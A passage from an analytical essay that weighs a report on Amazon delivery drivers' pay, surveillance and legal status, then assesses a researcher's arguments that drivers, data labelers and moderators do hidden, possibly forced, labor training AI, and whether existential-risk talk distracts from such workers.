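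Interviews can show that a problem exists and how it comes about, as Pablo's story does very well, but a claim about safety overall needs crash and injury data. The researchers also had strong views about Amazon. Williams had organized against the company, Hanna told Wilkins that it "would get rid of drivers altogether if they could," and DAIR reposted praise that called the project an example of Hanna's wish to turn researchers into organizers. This may have influenced who agreed to talk and which stories went into the report, though it doesn't make the drivers' accounts false.

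### What a larger survey found

In the same month, the Shift Project, a Harvard research group that surveys hourly workers, published a report on delivery workers that compared people in similar jobs at Amazon, UPS and FedEx (Shift Project, 2025). Amazon's drivers earned about $19 an hour, compared with $35 at UPS, according to the report's summary, *Amazon Drives Low Wages*. Among Amazon's drivers, 26% had gone hungry and 33% had been unable to cover their utility bills in the previous month. Nearly half had less than a year's experience. Among Amazon's drivers and warehouse workers together, 60% said technology monitored their speed and performance, far more than at the other two companies.

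Amazon reports higher pay than the survey found. It told Fortune (2024) that drivers' average pay would rise from $20.50 to nearly $22 an hour, and it later announced increases to nearly $23 and then, for 2027, to nearly $24, Newsroom America reported. The survey may have included answers from before some of these raises, and its respondents may have earned less than average. Even by Amazon's figures, its drivers earn over $10 an hour less than UPS drivers.

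Much of that gap comes from seniority. Full-time UPS drivers in the Teamsters union earn about $23 to $48 an hour, according to Eidelson, so a new driver there may start near Amazon's average. But pay at UPS approaches $40 after ten years, and the survey found that Amazon drivers' pay does not rise with time.

The survey is better evidence than *Driven Down* of how common low pay and monitoring are. It supports the report's general account but does not confirm its wage theft estimates, because hourly rates cannot show whether drivers got paid for every hour they worked.

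### Who is responsible for the drivers?

*Driven Down* makes five recommendations, which Wilkins summarizes. Amazon should take direct responsibility for its drivers and sharply reduce surveillance. People should check the routes that software plans, or plan the routes themselves. Drivers should be able to report dangerous customers without penalty and know that Amazon will act. A person should review customers' complaints about drivers, which software now handles. Oddly, none of the recommendations in Wilkins's summary is for back pay.

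The recommendation about customers would cost Amazon little. Johnny said that people on his route had often pulled guns on drivers, and that Amazon promised to blacklist the house but did not. Another former driver, Michael Leib, testified that dogs had bitten him at a house and that Amazon promised to remove it from his route but did not.

Holding Amazon responsible for its drivers is much harder, and the best chance so far came from a case involving Ervin's company in Palmdale, California. His drivers joined the Teamsters in 2023, while Amazon was ending his contract. In September 2024 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces union rights, argued in a complaint that Amazon was their joint employer. That status would have required Amazon to share responsibility for the drivers with the contractor and bargain with their union.

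The case produced evidence that interviews could not, much of it from Amazon's own documents. The company approves each new hire, assigns the routes, sets rules for uniforms and even body odor, and can deactivate a driver. It also instructs contractors to tell drivers they are not Amazon employees. Amazon replied that contractors decide whom to hire and how many routes to run, that they can take other clients, and that its contract terms are common in the industry. It said it had dropped Ervin for safety violations. Contractors can make some decisions, but one that depends on Amazon for its routes and income probably could not change much of what drivers complained about.

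It did not lead to a ruling. In April 2026, under a new general counsel who had previously represented Amazon, the NLRB proposed a settlement. The drivers would get two weeks' pay, and Amazon would not admit wrongdoing or count as a joint employer. A judge approved the deal on May 18, and the union asked to appeal ten days later. No decision on the appeal has turned up, but it looks unlikely to succeed. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican to the board, which was likely to reconsider precedents that favor unions, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. By September the agency no longer disputed Amazon's position on the drivers, according to Noah's opinion piece *How Jeff Bezos’s Surrender to Trump Freed Him to Dodge Labor Laws* (2026).

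The Teamsters have since concentrated on New York. In August they accused Amazon and 13 contractors of closing depots without the notice that state law requires, and a city bill to make Amazon hire its drivers directly reached 34 sponsors, according to NationofChange's *Teamsters accuse Amazon and 13 subcontractors of skipping New York’s layoff notice* (2026). Supporters were still campaigning for it in late November. *DSA and union leaders push bill to recognize Amazon delivery drivers* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, objects that even the original version would have left Amazon in control of the pace of work and the surveillance. If that is right, New York could make Amazon directly responsible for its drivers, as the report demands, without addressing the report's complaints about cameras and routes.

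### Smart glasses

Amazon presented another device for drivers, smart glasses, on October 22, 2025, the same week that DAIR released the report, and had deployed thousands of them by November 2026, according to Garland (2026), in *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers*. The glasses show directions and drop-off instructions in the driver's field of view. They also photograph customers' homes, and customers cannot opt out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out*. Amazon said, "The intent has never been stuff like surveillance."

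In Jacobin, Calabria concedes that the glasses will probably make deliveries safer and packages easier to sort, since drivers will no longer have to look down at a phone. But the glasses switch on when the driver parks, just as the driver leaves the view of the van's cameras, and Calabria fears that drivers will be watched for their whole shift. The phone could already track drivers on foot, so the glasses add a camera on the walk to the door. How much this matters to drivers will depend on whether the images also reach their contractors and count toward their scores.

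## What does Williams argue about labor and AI, and does it hold?

Besides her concerns about pay and discipline, Williams objects to the cameras in Amazon's vans because she believes the drivers they film are training AI without knowing it. She calls this forced labor. She came to that view over several essays. The first ones, written with colleagues, make a broader and more cautious case about the people AI depends on.

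### The workers behind AI

In the Noema essay, Williams and colleagues call these people's labor "ghost work." They borrow the term from the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri, who use it for the hidden human labor behind automated services.

Their account begins with deep learning, the method behind most current AI, which needs huge numbers of examples to learn from. Few people took it seriously until researchers released ImageNet in 2009, a large collection of pictures labeled by people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Mechanical Turk let researchers split the labeling among many workers, sometimes for a few cents a task. In 2012 a deep-learning system easily beat its rivals in a contest based on ImageNet, and companies soon wanted much more labeled data. On this account, cheap labor was as important to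 modern AI as clever algorithms were.

The essay groups content moderators and Amazon's workers with the labelers. When moderators flag a violent video, their decisions also help train automatic filters. In Kenya, moderators working for Meta through the contractor Sama had 50 seconds to judge a video, however long it was. Drivers and warehouse workers produce data that Amazon might one day use to replace them. The essay also reports that Williams and many other drivers buckled their seatbelts behind their backs, because fastening them up to 300 times a day put them behind schedule. The monitoring system registered a fastened belt, so any AI trained on those records would have wrongly learned that the drivers were wearing their seatbelts.

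Grouping drivers with data labelers and moderators is a little loose. Labelers produce training data, but Amazon would need drivers to deliver packages even if it never trained a model. The claim that AI depends on low-paid workers fits labelers and moderators much better than drivers.

At the time, most research on AI ethics focused on removing bias from data and making systems more transparent. Williams and her co-authors wanted it to focus instead on workers organizing across borders, with well-paid engineers supporting lower-paid workers. Their main example is Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers at Amazon's headquarters who helped organize a climate walkout in 2019. Amazon disciplined them for the walkout, they said, but fired them only after their group invited office workers to hear warehouse workers talk about the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings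 illegal, and Amazon settled. The timing fits the authors' view that executives fear this kind of solidarity most, though it is only one case.

They also predicted that companies would spread harmful systems more slowly if they could not exploit labor, because of the cost. This looks doubtful now. AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers far more than the labelers in the essay earned to write and grade training examples, and development has still sped up. Better pay for labelers probably wouldn't slow the industry much, which also means the industry can afford it. Organizing has meanwhile moved in the direction Williams and her coauthors wanted. In April 2025, content moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi.

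### When visibility is not enough

*Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023), published a year after the Noema essay, describes three groups of people whose work for AI goes unseen. Ordinary users help for free when they solve a reCAPTCHA puzzle to prove they are human or give a chatbot's answer a thumbs up. Others do work that companies present as AI, such as the workers in Madagascar who watched feeds from supposedly smart security cameras. The third group is people in poorer countries who label data and sort disturbing material for very low pay.

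The pay gap is the best evidence in the essay. Contractors in the United States earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 for similar work for the same client, some of which involved sorting descriptions of child abuse and torture. This more than sevenfold gap is larger than the difference in prices between the two countries, although people who commission such work often say that $2 is fair by local standards and that higher wages would disrupt local economies. The rates date from 2023 or earlier, when companies were building the first popular chatbots, so they don't show what workers earn today.

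The case for counting users as workers is weaker. Someone who rates a film on Netflix gets better recommendations in return and can stop at any time. Williams and Miceli recognize this difficulty and distinguish such users from employees, students and refugees who cannot easily refuse. They also rely too heavily on an investment firm's finding that 40% of 2,830 European "AI startups" showed no evidence of using AI. They take it as a sign of how often companies pass off human labor as AI, but a company that exaggerates its AI can be running on ordinary software instead.

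By 2023 the press was covering data work widely, but the authors thought publicity alone would change little. They wanted companies to tell people how their data is used, let them opt out, and give them a chance to seek payment. They also wanted wages to reflect the value of the work, wherever the worker lives. That would be hard to apply, since nobody can easily say how much one labeled picture adds to a company's revenue. Governments could more easily enforce a minimum wage based on living costs.

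Williams applies a similar argument to race in *What Senator Cory Booker gets wrong about Black people and AI*, published in Visible Magazine. Booker had said that African Americans should be at the center of AI and "at the table for it." Williams answers that they are already at the center, as the people police, prisons and schools watch most closely. She thinks adding more Black people to the training data would not help and might make the surveillance work better.

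Williams is right that a more accurate system can still do harm if the police point it at the wrong people. But more varied data could fix one of her examples, in which prisons turn away visitors because facial recognition works badly on dark skin. Booker's remark was also about who helps build AI, not just about data. In *Senator Cory Booker leads discussion on potential harms and opportunities*, Sayles covered what was probably the same event, where a speaker urged Black people to be in the rooms where developers make decisions. Williams wants something similar, since she complains that Booker spoke to executives and left out the people their products harm. She also makes a serious error in saying that 75% of American prisoners are Black, when the true figure is about a third.

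### Where does the drivers' footage go?

In *Zombie Trainers and a New Era of Forced Labor*, which she wrote alone for Miceli's Data Workers' Inquiry, Williams coined the term "zombie trainers" for people who train AI without knowing it. The essay is undated, but her author note suggests she wrote it between September 2023 and May 2024. Her examples are delivery drivers, children who use school software, and prisoners and their families, whose phone calls she says Amazon monitors and uses to build AI. DAIR's *The Exploited Labor Behind AI* has since adopted the term.

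The drivers are her most detailed example. In 2023 she and Miceli wrote only that the camera company Netradyne was "suspected" of using the footage to make 3D maps for self-driving vehicles. In the later essay she treats this as fact. She writes that Netradyne had collected 500 million miles of road data, and that Hyundai became its partner to avoid paying people to collect such data.

Much of this is true of Netradyne's business. Netradyne (2018) announced in December that it would help a Hyundai subsidiary build detailed maps for autonomous vehicles, after nearly a year of trials in parts of the United States. Hyundai's innovation arm invested in Netradyne the next year. According to Symonds (2019), carmakers found it too expensive to put enough mapping vehicles on the road, and Netradyne's cameras were already in commercial fleets. Hyundai was therefore getting mapping data from those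 fleets' drivers that it would otherwise have had to pay to collect. Neither announcement mentions paying the drivers.

But the 500 million miles came from other companies' drivers. Netradyne (2020) announced that figure in January 2020, when its customers included trucking, limousine and delivery companies. Amazon began its pilot that April and had covered just over two million miles by October, according to TechTarget's *Experts raise privacy concerns over Amazon fleet surveillance*. Williams also writes that she quit a month before Amazon made the cameras mandatory, but the general rollout became public about six months after she left.

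There is no public evidence that Amazon's footage reached Hyundai, although Netradyne could have used it for Hyundai's maps later. Netradyne had partnered with Hyundai, and in 2020 its chief executive said in Automotive Fleet that its data would be "immensely valuable" for autonomous vehicles. Amazon's *Ground transportation privacy policy* (2023) lets outside companies use the footage only to provide or improve services for Amazon and its contractors, and Amazon says it does not sell the footage. Using it in Hyundai's maps would seem to break those terms, but they date from two years after the rollout, and outsiders cannot check whether companies follow them.

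But Amazon drivers do help improve AI and maps in other ways. Under Amazon's policy, a camera may upload footage when it detects something "useful to improve maps and routing," and Amazon may use recordings to make the cameras' alerts more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement to TechTarget, which dismissed critics who claimed the cameras were for anything other than safety.

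Netradyne's *Privacy Policy* provides more support. Unless a contract or the law prevents it, Netradyne collects training data from drivers by default. It keeps less than 0.1% of recorded video for this purpose, but Netradyne (2026) now claims 150 billion minutes of driving data, and 0.1% of that would be 2.5 million hours. Drivers can ask to opt out, but Netradyne may continue using images it has already selected.

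The company is also more likely to select a clip when a driver or customer reports that the camera made a mistake. A driver who disputes a false alarm to protect a score may therefore be correcting Netradyne's software without pay. This is a better example of a zombie trainer than the Hyundai maps, because the company itself describes the practice. The practice isn't completely hidden, since drivers could read about it in the privacy policies, but few people read those closely.

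### Is it forced labor?

Williams calls such hidden work "forced labor by way of fraud" and says it is already illegal. Her claim is stronger under the international legal definition of forced labor than under the American one.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, defines forced labor as work that someone has not offered voluntarily and does "under the menace of any penalty." The definition applies to any type of employment (Andrees 2008, *Forced Labour and Human Trafficking*), so Amazon could not escape it just because contractors hire its drivers. The European Labour Authority's *Forced labour* adds that voluntary work requires free and informed consent. The ILO's 2012 survey guidelines, quoted on the website Chocolate Glossary, also count forcing people to do tasks they did not agree to when hired as forced labor.

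Williams has a reasonable starting point. In 2021, about 75,000 drivers received a form asking them to agree to biometric monitoring or lose their jobs, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon sends thousands of US drivers biometric monitoring consent forms*. Drivers hired before the cameras arrived had never agreed to them. If they didn't know that their footage might improve an AI product, their consent was not fully informed.

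But the drivers could still quit, and the only penalty was losing the job. If that were enough, almost any employer who added an unwelcome duty and fired people for refusing it would be using forced labor. Another problem is that zombie trainers don't know about their second job, and nobody can threaten people into doing a task they don't know exists. The threat made drivers accept the camera, which is not quite the same as making them train AI.

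American law is stricter. The federal statute in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers labor obtained through force, serious harm, abuse of the law, or a scheme to make people believe that they or someone else will suffer serious harm or physical restraint if they stop, but it doesn't cover labor obtained through fraud alone. The U.S. Department of Justice says Congress wrote the law to cover more kinds of coercion after the Supreme Court had required physical or legal force. Serious harm can now be financial, so a driver facing ruin might have an argument, but a court would probably require more than the ordinary threat of dismissal.

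Her other examples have a different weakness. Prisoners and schoolchildren have even less freedom to refuse than drivers, but a phone call home or a web search is not clearly work. Williams is more persuasive when she objects that companies take valuable data from people who are in no position to refuse. Privacy law could address that without anyone having to prove forced labor. The unpaid "homework" that Mentor assigns to drivers is plainly work, so she can rely on ordinary wage law there.

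### Does talk of superintelligence distract from workers?

Williams and her co-authors open the Noema essay by attacking science fiction. They call the idea of superintelligent machines "far from reality" and say it distracts people from the workers behind AI. Their judgment of the technology, written in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, has aged badly. By late 2026, AI can do a full day of a skilled programmer's work on its own and has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities.

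The case for fair pay, paid hours and informed consent does not depend on how capable AI is. A moderator in Kenya deserves decent wages and psychological support whether or not the filter she trains works well. Better AI makes one of the essay's concerns more pressing, since self-driving vehicles are now a more realistic threat to drivers' jobs. But it is no longer reasonable to dismiss powerful AI as a fantasy in order to draw attention to workers.

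Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of the separate claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different risks.

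The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group of the last and largest experiment, people rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

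This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about future dangers stop caring about present ones. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people read a few headlines, not how newspapers allocate space or how governments allocate time. The present harms they discuss also don't include the treatment of data workers, and someone could worry about both deepfakes and extinction without having heard of data labelers.

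A better defense of Williams and her co-authors is that politicians have limited time, even if survey respondents can worry about several risks at once. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how existential risk had reached the White House and Downing Street by late 2023. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. This warning shows that others shared the concern, but showing that the distraction happened would require examples of labor protections that governments dropped or delayed because they were focused on extinction risk.

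An organizer may care more about which message gets people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages described harms close to home, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. That supports Williams's habit of starting with the driver and the schoolchild, although it is unclear whether people will worry as much about a stranger's working conditions as about their own jobs.
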